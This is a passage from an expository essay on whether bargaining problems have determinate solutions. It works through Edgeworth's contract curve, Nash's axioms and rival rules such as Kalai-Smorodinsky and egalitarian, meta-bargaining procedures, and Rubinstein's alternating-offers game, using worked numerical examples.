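# Do bargaining problems always have a determinate solution?

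## What is a bargaining problem, and what would it mean for it to have a determinate solution?

A bargaining problem is a situation in which several agents can all gain by agreeing but rank the worthwhile agreements differently. For example, a firm and a union would both lose from a strike, but they disagree about the wage. Economists and game theorists who study bargaining often ask whether the facts of the situation (what the agents could do together, and what each of them wants) are enough to fix the agreement. If they are, the problem has a determinate solution, though writers have meant several different things by "fix".

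### Two examples and the terms they need

In the standard description, from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), a bargaining problem consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains all the combinations of payoffs that the agents could bring about together, and the disagreement point is the combination they receive if they reach no agreement. Two conditions keep the problem from being trivial. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth 1977) considers only cases in which both sides could benefit. *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution* (Anbarci, Rong and Roy) also excludes cases in which everyone could have their best outcome at once, since there would then be nothing to bargain about.

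Suppose two agents have 100 dollars to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The first agent's payoff from x dollars is x. The second's is the square root of x, so it gets a payoff of 5 from 25 dollars and 10 from the whole sum. These payoffs are utilities in the sense Nash adopted from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, so the payoff of a gamble is the average of its prizes' payoffs, weighted by their chances. The square root therefore describes an agent that dislikes risk. A fair coin toss for the whole 100 dollars has a payoff of 5 for the second agent, the same as 25 dollars for certain, while the first agent values the toss the same as 50 dollars for certain. An even split gives the payoffs (50, 7.07), but the unit of each agent's scale is arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that the first agent is seven times as pleased.

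An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no alternative is better for one agent without being worse for another. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. If the two agents share out only 80 of the 100 dollars, sharing out the other 20 would be a Pareto improvement. Any division of the full 100 dollars is efficient, because giving one agent more means giving the other less. For example, going from an even split to 75 and 25 dollars changes the payoffs from (50, 7.07) to (75, 5).

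The other example is the scheduling game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025). Two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant names one of three time slots, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same slot.

| What the assistants name | Payoff to the first person | Payoff to the second person |
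|---|---|---|
| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They name different slots | 0 | 0 |

This game has three obvious Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. If both agents name slot 1, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds for slots 2 and 3. The slot 3 equilibrium is inefficient, because moving together to slot 1 would give the first agent 3 and leave the second no worse off.

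The assistants can easily name different slots, even though doing so is not an equilibrium. Suppose the first assistant is sure that the other will name slot 1 or slot 2, and gives slot 1 a probability of p. Its expected payoff is 3p if it holds out for slot 1 and 1 − p if it gives way and names slot 2, so holding out is better whenever p exceeds one quarter. If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will give way, both hold out and both get nothing. This is called miscoordination, where agents lock in demands that cannot all be met.

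Lotteries enlarge the feasible set, but the agents can still disagree about which lottery to use, just as they disagreed about the slot. If both follow a fair coin, with slot 1 on heads and slot 2 on tails, each expects 2. The first agent would prefer a coin that lands heads six times in ten, which would give it an expected 2.2 and the other 1.8.

### Edgeworth's two traders

The suspicion that nothing in such a situation fixes the agreement is older than game theory. In 1881 the economist Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined Robinson Crusoe hiring Friday. They have two quantities to settle, the wage x and the labour y, and each man's utility depends on both. Edgeworth called a contract a settlement if no change to it could win the consent of all the parties. To find the settlements, write P for Crusoe's utility and Π for Friday's. From most pairs (x, y), some small change raises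 P and Π together. There is no such change where the two men's indifference curves touch (an indifference curve joins the contracts that one man likes equally well) and their interests pull in opposite directions. At such a point

∂P/∂x · ∂Π/∂y − ∂P/∂y · ∂Π/∂x = 0.

That is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a line, which Edgeworth named the contract curve. Because each man can refuse to trade, the bargain must lie between the point where Friday does no better than he would working alone and the point where Crusoe gains nothing. Any point between these limits could be the bargain, and moving from one to another makes one man better off and the other worse off.

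Competition can shorten this stretch of the curve. Suppose a second employer and a second labourer join, with the same tastes as the first pair. If the terms strongly favour labour, one labourer can now make a deal with both employers that all three prefer, and the labourer left out has to come back asking for less. If the terms strongly favour employers, the same process works against them. Each further pair of traders removes more of the curve, and with indefinitely many pairs, only the point where supply equals demand remains. So for Edgeworth, determinacy came in degrees and was lowest with two isolated traders. He thought that trade unions would make indeterminate contracts more common because they turn many bargainers into one.

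Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the time, tried to defend a determinate result for the isolated pair. According to HET Website's *Determinacy Restored*, a history of the dispute, Marshall assumed that the traders made small binding exchanges as long as the buyer valued the next unit more than the seller did. If an extra unit of money is worth the same to a trader however much he holds, this process always ends with the same quantity of goods changing hands. Edgeworth replied that the sum of money paid for those goods was still indeterminate. His reply seems decisive, because Marshall had fixed only the total gain from trade, and the traders were bargaining over how to divide it.

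### The same gap in a simpler game

The indeterminacy in Edgeworth's loose picture of haggling, which has no rules about who may propose what, persists even in a game with very strict rules that Nash published in 1953. In the Nash demand game, two players state their demands at the same moment. If the demands are jointly feasible, each player receives what he demanded. Otherwise, both receive their disagreement payoffs.

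Suppose the first agent in the division example demands 60 dollars and the second demands 40. If the first asks for 61 instead, the demands exceed 100 and it gets nothing. If it asks for 59, it gets only 59. The second agent can't gain by changing its demand either, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, including those that leave one agent with nothing. Each agent does best by demanding whatever the other leaves, so if both expect a particular division of the 100 dollars, neither can gain by demanding a different share.

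In another equilibrium, both players demand the full 100 and get nothing. A player who lowers their demand to 99, or even 50, still gets nothing because the other player is demanding everything. Anbarci and colleagues call this the chilling-effect equilibrium. It is worse than a clash in the scheduling game, where an assistant that foresaw the clash would want to give way.

The second agent's dislike of risk has played no part in any of this. As long as both players prefer more money to less, the list of equilibria is the same for a timid bargainer as for a bold one. Anyone who thinks that timidity should cost a bargainer something will have to bring in more than the idea of equilibrium. (The Nash solution, a rule that Nash derived from axioms and that selects the agreement with the largest product of gains, does take account of it. It shares only a name with the Nash equilibrium.)

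### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls a bargaining problem determinate could be making any of these claims:

1. A reasonable rule selects one agreement.
2. A stated negotiating procedure has one equilibrium.
3. Rationality alone requires one outcome.
4. An observer can predict what actual bargainers will do.

They are easy to run together, and quite different evidence bears on them.

It is easy to state a rule that selects one agreement. "Divide the money equally" does so in the division example, and so does "give it all to the taller one". It is harder to show that a rule is reasonable. Edgeworth argued that contract between two parties is indeterminate, but he also proposed that an arbitrator should choose the point on the contract curve with the greatest total utility. He thought that self-interested parties might accept this, since each would be giving up an uncertain chance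 of a better bargain for a certainty. These views are consistent, because he denied that bargaining would lead to one point, not that an arbitrator could recommend one. His rule does need a common measure of utility, though. With the original payoffs in the division example, the total is greatest when the second agent gets 25 cents. If we multiply all of the second agent's payoffs by ten, which describes exactly the same preferences, its share becomes 25 dollars. Edgeworth believed that one could compare units of pleasure between people. For anyone who doubts this, the agreement his rule selects depends on which scales someone chooses for the payoffs.

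If a bargaining procedure has a single equilibrium, the outcome is determinate, but only given that procedure. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 dollars, and the first makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer in whole dollars. If the second accepts any positive sum and refuses zero, the first will keep 99 dollars. If the second makes the offer instead, and the first responds by the same rule, the shares are reversed. If the agents are free to choose their procedure, that choice becomes another thing to bargain over. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) distinguished this approach, which models the negotiation and analyses it as a game, from the axiomatic approach, which lists general properties that a solution should have and deduces that only one outcome has them.

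The claim about rationality is much stronger than either, because it has to hold whatever rule the parties favour and can't depend on a convenient choice of procedure. In his first paper on bargaining, Nash at least leans towards this claim. He describes a solution as the amount of satisfaction that each individual "should expect to get", and says a few pages later that the same point represents the agreements the two might regard as "fair bargains". But a bargainer can easily expect an agreement without thinking it fair, or the reverse. Nash also doesn't prove that a definite expectation exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had not tried to say what such a game is worth to each player, except when one player's gain is the other's loss. Nash states that it is "our viewpoint" that these games should have values, then asks what the values are. A follower of Edgeworth would reject the assumption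 that the games have values.

An outcome can be predictable even when theory doesn't single it out. In a town where everyone splits windfalls evenly, an observer can confidently forecast the next split from custom, even though 60 and 40 would be just as good an equilibrium. Conversely, a theorem about ideal bargainers may not predict what real ones do. Nash assumed that the two bargainers are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully and have equal bargaining skill. Edgeworth thought that where competition fails, the result depends on "higgling dodges and designing obstinacy" and other accidents that can't be calculated. Nash's assumption of equal skill removes from the model much of what Edgeworth thought would decide the outcome.

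### Too many solutions, or none

A theory can also fail to be determinate because it allows too many solutions or none at all. In the demand game, too many outcomes pass the test, and game theorists call the problem of choosing among them equilibrium selection. For a case with no solution, suppose two agents can share any sum below 100 dollars but not the full 100. Whatever they agree on, they could have shared slightly more, so no agreement is efficient and a rule that requires efficiency has no solution. Nash avoided this case by assuming that the feasible set includes its own boundary. A theorist can add a requirement to narrow down multiple solutions, but has to give one up when there is no solution.

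A solution can also be partly determinate. In the usual technical sense, a bargaining solution is a rule that assigns an agreement to every problem in some class, but we can let the rule assign a set of agreements. In the division example, a rule that established only that neither agent should get less than 30 dollars would exclude many divisions without choosing among the rest.

Bargainers may not even need a unique division. Edgeworth thought deadlock was the characteristic evil of indeterminate contract, and he looked for a principle that would pick out one point on the contract curve. But bargainers can also deal with deadlock directly. Suppose that each assistant in the scheduling game names its own favourite slot, but both have instructions to switch to slot 3 if their choices differ. Each side then gets 1 instead of 0, and nobody has to decide whether slot 1 or slot 2 is the right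 answer. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, bargainers who can make such conditional arrangements will secure a minimum payoff of this kind without first agreeing on one particular improvement. They also raise the worry that a bargainer may turn down a fallback for fear of losing bargaining power. If that worry can be met, bargainers may need only a way to avoid the worst outcomes.

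## Do reasonable axioms single out one agreement?

In 1950 Nash listed a few conditions that he thought a solution should meet, and proved that only the Nash solution, the agreement with the largest product of gains, meets all of them. The proof is sound, but economists have since derived other rules from other conditions. In the division example, these rules give the first agent anything from about 9.50 dollars to 99.75 dollars.

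In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) explains two ways to defend such a condition, or axiom. The axiom may describe how bargainers of a certain kind behave, or it may express what people would want from an arbitrator. Efficiency can be defended in both ways, because neither rational bargainers nor a good arbitrator would pass up an agreement that was better for everyone. Other axioms are easier to accept on one reading than on the other.

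### Nash's axioms and his proof

Nash set both payoffs at disagreement to zero and assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two feasible payoff pairs is also feasible. He then required the following:

1. Efficiency: the agents don't settle on an outcome if another feasible outcome is better for both.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two agents' payoffs leaves the feasible set unchanged, they receive equal payoffs.
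3. Scale invariance: multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by a positive number doesn't change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still feasible, it remains the solution.

Symmetry expresses Nash's assumption that the two bargainers have equal skill. Scale invariance follows from his use of utilities, whose units are arbitrary. Independence is harder to justify. Nash argued that if two rational people would accept a bargain as fair given a large set of options, they should also be willing to rule out in advance some of the options they weren't going to choose.

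In the division example, if the first agent gets x dollars, the product of the payoffs is x√(100 − x). This is largest when its square, x²(100 − x), is largest. The derivative of the square is 200x − 3x², which is zero at x = 66.67, so the first agent gets 66.67 dollars and the second gets 33.33. Their payoffs are 66.67 and 5.77. The proof that the axioms allow no other agreement takes four steps.

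Scale invariance allows us to change the units first. We divide the first agent's payoffs by 66.67 and the second's by 5.77, so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). Every product shrinks by the same factor, so this point still has the largest product, which is now 1.

Next, show that no feasible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. Suppose that (1 + a, 1 + b) did, so that a + b is positive. By convexity, the agents could also go just a small fraction t of the way from (1, 1) to that point. The product there would be

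(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

When t is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one and the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product, so no such point exists.

The feasible set fits inside a square that has one side on the line where the payoffs add up to 2 and is symmetric about the line of equal payoffs. If everything in the square were feasible, symmetry would require equal payoffs, and efficiency would require the largest equal payoffs available, which are (1, 1).

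The last step removes the imaginary options. The point (1, 1) is feasible in the real problem, so by independence it is also the solution there. In the original units, it is the division into 66.67 and 33.33 dollars.

The product rule satisfies the axioms. Raising both payoffs raises the product, a change of units multiplies every product by the same number, and the best point in a set is still the best in any subset that contains it. In a symmetric set, the rule picks equal payoffs, because an unequal pair with the highest product would tie with its mirror image, and convexity rules out ties for the highest product.

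The third step requires payoffs that neither agent could get. In the original units, the line along the side of the square runs from a payoff of 133.33 for the first agent to a payoff of 11.55 for the second, although there are only 100 dollars to divide. Critics of the independence axiom have focused on this use of impossible options.

### How much each axiom contributes

Without symmetry, the axioms no longer single out one agreement. Kıbrıs describes a family of weighted Nash rules that satisfy all the other axioms. Each rule maximises the product of one agent's gain raised to the power p and the other's raised to the power 1 − p, where p stands for the first agent's bargaining power. In the division example, the first agent gets 200p/(1 + p) dollars, which is 66.67 if p is one half, 50 if p is one third, and any other sum between 0 and 100 for a suitable p. So the theorem yields one agreement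 only because Nash assumed equal skill, and anyone who rejects that assumption needs another way to determine p.

Efficiency, by contrast, is almost redundant. Roth showed that it can be replaced with individual rationality, here meaning that both agents do better than at disagreement. Suppose a rule chose the payoffs (30, 3) in the division example even though (60, 6) is feasible. If both agents' payoffs are halved, the solution becomes (15, 1.5) by scale invariance. But the halved set lies inside the original one, since a coin toss between any agreement and disagreement gives half that agreement's payoffs. The halved set also contains (30, 3), which is half of (60, 6). By independence, the solution should therefore still be (30, 3), which contradicts the result from scale invariance.

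Scale invariance still lets the agreement depend on each agent's attitude to risk. A stronger axiom would make it depend only on the order in which each agent ranks the outcomes. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that with two agents and infinitely many outcomes, the only rules satisfying this stronger axiom either always give everything to one particular agent or always choose disagreement.

Two agents divide one dollar, and each values money at face value. Replacing the first agent's payoff u with u², and the second's payoff v with 1 − (1 − v)², changes neither agent's ranking of the divisions. If the first agent gets u dollars, the new payoffs are u² and 1 − u², which still add up to 1, so the feasible set is unchanged. A rule that chose equal payoffs before must therefore choose them again, but equal payoffs now give the first agent about 71 cents instead of 50.

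Attitudes to risk therefore have to matter in Nash's theory. The second agent's dislike of risk reduces its share from 50 dollars to 33.33, so it has a reason to hide that dislike. If it passes as indifferent to risk, the product becomes x(100 − x) and the money is split evenly. Kıbrıs credits Crawford and Varian with showing in 1979 that under the Nash rule each agent does best to claim as little aversion to risk as it can, whatever the other claims. With a single good to divide, the result is an even split. An arbitrator who has to rely on the agents' reports would therefore not reach the division that the axioms single out for their true preferences.

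### Rules from other axioms

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff gives an example in which the independence axiom leads to an odd result. Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it, but Abe wants only two thirds. Each person's payoff is the fraction they get of the amount they want, so if Bea's payoff is b, Abe's is 1.5(1 − b), up to a maximum of 1. The product of their payoffs is largest at b = 0.5, so the Nash solution gives each of them half the serving. Abe then has 75 percent of what he wants and Bea has 50 percent.

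They would also have split the broccoli evenly if Abe had wanted all of it. An even split is still available when he wants less, so independence requires them to keep it. Nalebuff finds this unsettling, since Abe is in effect claiming credit for giving up broccoli he doesn't want.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives both agents the same fraction of their ideal payoffs. An agent's ideal payoff is the most they could get without leaving the other worse off than at disagreement. Abe and Bea would each get 60 percent of their ideal payoff, because b = 1.5(1 − b) when b = 0.6.

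Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaced independence with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, an agent must not lose when the feasible set grows and the other agent's ideal payoff stays the same. The Nash solution violates it. Suppose Abe and Bea's feasible set at first had corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so the Nash solution gives each 0.6. If the set then grows into the one in the broccoli example, both ideal payoffs are still 1, but Bea's payoff falls to 0.5.

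The same two sets illustrate the proof of their theorem. In the smaller set, symmetry and efficiency require the solution to be (0.6, 0.6). By monotonicity, neither agent can get less in the larger set. Since (0.6, 0.6) is efficient there too, neither can get more without the other getting less, so the solution stays the same. For any other problem, we can choose units in which both ideal payoffs are 1 and build the smaller set in the same way.

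In the division example, the ideal payoffs are 100 and 10, so the rule requires x/100 = √(100 − x)/10. If k = x/100, this becomes k² = 1 − k. The positive solution is k = 0.618, so the first agent gets 61.80 dollars.

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, gives both agents the same gain over disagreement. This requires x = √(100 − x), or x² + x − 100 = 0, so the first agent gets $9.51 and the second gets the other $90.49. The rule doesn't satisfy scale invariance, but neither agent ever loses when the feasible set grows, even if the ideal payoffs change. It can be wasteful. If one agent can never get more than 1, and the other could get 3 without reducing the first agent's payoff, the rule still gives them 1 each.

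The utilitarian rule, which is Edgeworth's, picks the agreement with the greatest total utility. It leaves the second agent only 25 cents of the 100 dollars, because x + √(100 − x) is greatest when √(100 − x) = 1/2. The rule satisfies independence but neither scale invariance nor monotonicity. It also ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave an agent worse off than with no agreement. If each agent's utility equals the number of dollars they receive, every division of the 100 dollars has the same total, so the rule does not single out one agreement.

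Multiplying the second agent's payoffs by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the Nash solution doesn't change. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution doesn't change either, because the second agent's ideal payoff is also multiplied by ten. The egalitarian condition becomes x = 10√(100 − x), or x² + 100x − 10,000 = 0, which gives x = 61.80. The utilitarian condition becomes √(100 − x) = 5, which gives x = 75.

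| Rule | First agent's share | Its share when the second agent's payoffs are ten times as large | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $66.67 | $66.67 | Monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | $61.80 | $61.80 | Independence |
| Egalitarian | $9.51 | $61.80 | Scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | $99.75 | $75.00 | Scale invariance and monotonicity |

Someone who thinks payoffs describe only each agent's own preferences will take the two lower rows as a refutation of those rules. An egalitarian could answer that if the second agent really gains ten times as much from money, this is a new fact that should change the division. The axioms can't settle this dispute, since it is about whether to accept one of them, scale invariance.

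All four rules depend only on payoffs. If two negotiations have the same feasible set and the same disagreement point, each rule gives the same payoffs in both, even if one is about an inheritance and the other about wages for work already done. Kıbrıs notes that critics have objected to this. Someone who thinks that whoever earned the money should keep most of it would reject all four.

### Why the Nash solution needs lotteries

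In the scheduling game without lotteries, the product of the payoffs is 3 at slot 1, 3 at slot 2 and 1 at slot 3, so two outcomes tie for the largest. Symmetry makes things worse. The game looks the same from both sides, so the agents should get equal payoffs, but the only outcomes with equal payoffs are slot 3 and no meeting, and slot 3 is inefficient. (Nash's own version of efficiency would just let it through, because no other slot is better for both agents at once.)

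If the agents can use lotteries, the tie disappears. When they meet in slot 1 with probability q and otherwise in slot 2, their expected payoffs are 1 + 2q and 3 − 2q. The product is 3 + 4q − 4q², which reaches its maximum of 4 at q = 1/2. Nash's axioms therefore select an equal chance of each slot, even though the agents might disagree about what the probabilities should be.

In any convex problem, only one point can have the largest product. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are different points that both have the product k, with k positive. The product at their midpoint is (2k + ad + bc)/4. Since ad and bc multiply to k² and aren't equal, their sum is more than 2k, so the midpoint has a product greater than k. The midpoint is feasible because the problem is convex, so two points can't tie for the largest product.

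Whether the midpoint is feasible depends on the situation. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who can't decide between the park and the cinema could toss a coin or let the choice depend on Sunday's weather. The theory assumes that each of them values the coin toss at the average of their values for the two outings, and that both follow the result. If the loser can refuse to go, the midpoint is not feasible in practice.

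The economist Peitler argues that randomising can't make a rational choice strictly better or strictly worse, and that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both fail this requirement. In the scheduling game, for example, an arbitrator who maximises the product ranks slots 1 and 2 equally but ranks a coin toss between them above either. Peitler derives the relative utilitarian rule from this requirement and some standard axioms. The rule adds up the payoffs after setting each agent's ideal payoff to 1. In the scheduling game, however, slot 1, slot 2 and every lottery between them have the same total, so the rule doesn't single one out.

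### When the agents disagree about the axioms

Nalebuff once negotiated on behalf of a company with a partner 2,000 times its size. Together they could save $5 million. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered far more to the small company, so $1 million would give it about as much utility as $4 million would give the partner. Nalebuff's side answered that if money mattered so little to the partner, it could easily give up $4 million. Both sides appealed to equality, but the partner measured gains from the deal, while Nalebuff's side measured sacrifices from an ideal result.

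Nash's axioms give an even split in a case like this, because once each side's ideal payoff is 1, equal gains are also equal sacrifices. With the broccoli, the two measures lead to different splits. Nalebuff restates all four of Nash's axioms in terms of what each person gives up, and concludes that Bea should get two thirds of the serving instead of half. Abe doesn't want one third of it, so Bea gets that third and they split the rest equally. Abe will therefore want to bargain in terms of gains and Bea in terms of sacrifices, even if they accept the same axioms.

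Nalebuff therefore weakens the independence axiom so that it applies only if the two problems have the same ideal payoffs. This blocks the step in Nash's proof that needs impossible options. Together with the other axioms and a technical continuity condition, the weaker axiom no longer selects one agreement, but it confines the solution to the range between the relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the division example, the relative utilitarian rule maximises x/100 + √(100 − x)/10 and gives the first agent 75 dollars. The first agent's share must therefore be between 61.80 and 75 dollars, which excludes an even split and includes the Nash solution. For each end of the range, Nalebuff gives a further axiom that selects it, but the two agents prefer different ends.

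Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, also supports the Nash solution without the independence axiom, replacing it with a principle of distributive justice called the Suppes-Sen principle. Under this principle, an outcome is unacceptable if swapping the agents' payoffs gives a result that is worse for both agents than some other feasible outcome. In the division example, the even split has payoffs (50, 7.07). If we multiply the second agent's payoffs by nine, the even split becomes (50, 63.6) and the Nash solution becomes (66.7, 52.0). Swapping the payoffs of the even split then gives (63.6, 50), which is worse for both agents than the Nash solution.

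For any outcome with a smaller product, some choice of units gives the same result, so only the Nash solution remains. The argument is elegant, but it compares the two agents' payoffs in units chosen to make the comparison work. Anyone who accepts scale invariance because such comparisons are meaningless has little reason to care about the swap.

### Bargaining over the rules

If the agents can't agree on a rule, perhaps they could bargain over the choice of rule too. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed a procedure for this. Each agent announces a rule and demands the payoff its rule would give it. If the demands conflict, the agents discard every outcome that would give either of them more than it demanded, apply their rules to what is left, and repeat.

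Suppose that in the division example the first agent announces the Nash rule and the second announces Kalai and Smorodinsky's. They demand 66.67 and 38.20 dollars, which together exceed the amount available. Outcomes that give either agent more than it demanded are then removed. The Nash solution is still feasible, so the first agent's demand doesn't change. But the second agent's ideal payoff has fallen from 10 to 6.18, and its rule now gives it 35.62 dollars. The second agent's next demands are 34.44 and 33.88, approaching 33.33, its share under the Nash rule. If both agents had announced Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the first would have gained by switching to Nash's.

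*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* shows that only the Nash rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem. Other rules can be equilibria in particular problems. For example, if both agents value money at face value, every rule van Damme allowed them to announce recommends an even split, so their choice of rule makes no difference.

The result depends on restricting agents to rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant. The rules must also be sensitive to risk, meaning that an agent benefits when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. These conditions exclude the egalitarian rule, which isn't scale invariant, and "I get everything", which isn't symmetric. An agent that could announce "I get everything" would repeat it in every round, and the procedure might never reach an agreement. So the agents have to agree on most of Nash's axioms before they start.

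They can disagree only about independence, and here the procedure favours the Nash rule. Van Damme's justification, which Nalebuff quotes, is that a player who asks for a certain amount admits that he shouldn't get more, so higher payoffs are irrelevant. But Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule treats an agent's best possible payoff as relevant even though the agent won't receive it. The second agent retreats because the procedure discards the higher payoffs in each round. Someone who prefers Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule because it takes best possible payoffs into account would have good reason to refuse the procedure.

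The procedure can also waste money. If each agent in the division example announces the rule that favours the other, they demand 61.80 and 33.33 dollars, and the remaining 4.87 is lost because neither may receive more than it asked for. Naeve-Steinweg (1999), in *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, pointed out that the procedure isn't always efficient and proposed a modified version with the same conclusions about the Nash solution. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, also removed the list of allowed rules by designing a procedure that lets the agents announce any bargaining solution and still supports Nash's. This answers the complaint about the list, but the agents still have to accept his procedure.

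Other procedures select other rules. In 1988 Youngsub Chun changed van Damme's procedure so that only Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is an equilibrium in every problem. Chun's version could also be inefficient, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) corrects this while still selecting the same rule. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) presents another variant of Chun's procedure, in which only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every problem.

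Some procedures don't discard high payoffs. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), the agents improve the disagreement point step by step until it reaches an efficient outcome. In *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012), the procedure leads to the Nash solution if the two agents start from particular egalitarian ideas of fairness that are dual to each other.

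Two agents who disagree about the rule therefore have reason to disagree about the procedure. In the division example, the first agent would want van Damme's procedure, which gives it 66.67 dollars. The second would do better under Chun's, and with the original payoffs it would do best under the egalitarian variant, where it could get more than 90 dollars.

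## Do the rules of negotiation fix a single outcome for two bargainers?

Two agents who can't agree on a rule for dividing their gains can still negotiate. The procedure they follow, such as taking turns to make offers, is itself a game, and it may have only one equilibrium. Nash described one such procedure in 1953, and Ariel Rubinstein analysed a more realistic one in 1982. Under certain conditions both lead to the Nash solution. But small changes to the rules can undo this result, and some make wasteful delay an equilibrium.

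### Smoothing the demand game

The Nash demand game has many equilibria because an agent that asks for slightly too much is certain to get nothing. Nash addressed this by making the agents slightly unsure about which demands are feasible. Asking for a little more then only slightly raises the risk of getting nothing, and each agent has to weigh that risk against the gain.

Suppose that in the division example the sum available is somewhere between 99 and 101 dollars, and both agents have the same beliefs about it. The first demands x dollars and the second demands y. Let P be the probability that the sum covers both demands, and suppose P falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as x + y rises from 99 to 101. One more dollar raises the first agent's payoff by a fraction of about 1/x. It raises the second's by only about 1/(2y), because a square root grows half as fast, in proportion, as the number under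 it. At an equilibrium, each agent's proportional gain from asking for slightly more equals the proportional fall in P. That fall is the same for both agents, since P depends only on the total, so

1/x = 1/(2y), or x = 2y.

The first agent therefore demands between 66 and 67.33 dollars. As the uncertainty shrinks, its demand approaches 66.67 dollars, its share under the Nash solution.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, sketch a proof for any convex problem, assuming that P has no kinks. To see why kinks matter, suppose that the sum to be divided is equally likely to be anything between 99 and 101 dollars. If the agents demand 50 and 49 dollars, agreement is certain, but demanding one more cent brings a 0.5 percent risk of getting nothing. The first agent would risk an average loss of 25 cents to gain one cent, so it stays at 50. Almost every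 other division of 99 dollars is an equilibrium for the same reason. With a smooth P, the first cent above 99 dollars carries almost no risk, so both agents demand more.

The result also covers only equilibria with some chance of agreement. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to demand everything and get nothing, however smooth P is.

The agents must also face the same risk. In *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, Duman and Trockel (2020) let excessive demands reduce the two agents' chances at different rates. If the first agent's chance falls twice as fast as the second's, the condition above becomes x = y and the agents split the money evenly. Other ratios give other divisions, so Duman and Trockel conclude that the Nash solution is no more stable than any weighted version of it. But two agents with the same information have no obvious reason to assess the same risk differently, so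 Nash's smoothing still seems more natural, though it relies on an equality between the agents, much as his axioms relied on symmetry.

The equality can fail for ordinary reasons. Anbarci and colleagues analyse a demand game in which, if the demands clash, there is a small chance that an arbiter will impose one of them. The agents believe the arbiter will favour the first agent with probability q. The outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution with weights q and 1 − q as the chance of arbitration shrinks, under some conditions on how that chance varies with the demands. In the division example, if q is 1/3, the agents end up close to an even split.

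### Taking turns

In Rubinstein's game, one agent proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the other agent makes the next proposal, and they can go on like this forever. They have a reason to agree early because payoffs are worth less the later they come. Suppose for now that each agent's payoff is the amount of money it receives, and that each round of delay multiplies both agents' payoffs by a discount factor δ, which is less than 1. If δ is 0.9, 50 dollars one round later is worth 45 dollars now.

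Nash equilibrium alone doesn't narrow down the outcome here either. Suppose the second agent plans to refuse anything less than 70 dollars. The first agent's best reply is to offer 70. But if the first offered 65, the second would do better to accept, because even 70 dollars in the next round is worth only 63 now, so its threat to refuse is not credible. Rubinstein therefore used Reinhard Selten's stricter concept of subgame perfection, which requires each agent's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onwards, including points the agents don't expect to reach.

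Let x be the fraction of the money that the first agent keeps when it proposes, and y the fraction that the second keeps when it proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting now and proposing in the next round:

1 − x = δy
1 − y = δx

The only solution is x = y = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the first proposer keeps 52.63 dollars and offers 47.37, which is 90 percent of 52.63. The other agent accepts immediately.

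These equations describe one equilibrium, but more complicated strategies, such as punishing an agent for past greedy offers, might produce others. Avner Shaked and John Sutton ruled these out with a short argument. No proposer can get more than 100 dollars. An agent that refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth at most 90 dollars to it now. It will therefore accept anything above 90, and the current proposer is sure of at least 10. This is true of every proposer, so refusing must be worth at least 9 dollars, and the current proposer can't get more than 91. That means refusing is worth at most 81.90, and the proposer is sure of at least 18.10. Repeating these steps keeps shrinking the range of what the proposer can get until only 52.63 remains.

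In general, let M be the largest fraction a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and m the smallest. The same reasoning gives m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm. Subtracting the first from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

If the agents have different discount factors, the more patient one does better. With discount factors of 0.9 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second, the first gets 71.43 dollars when it makes the first offer.

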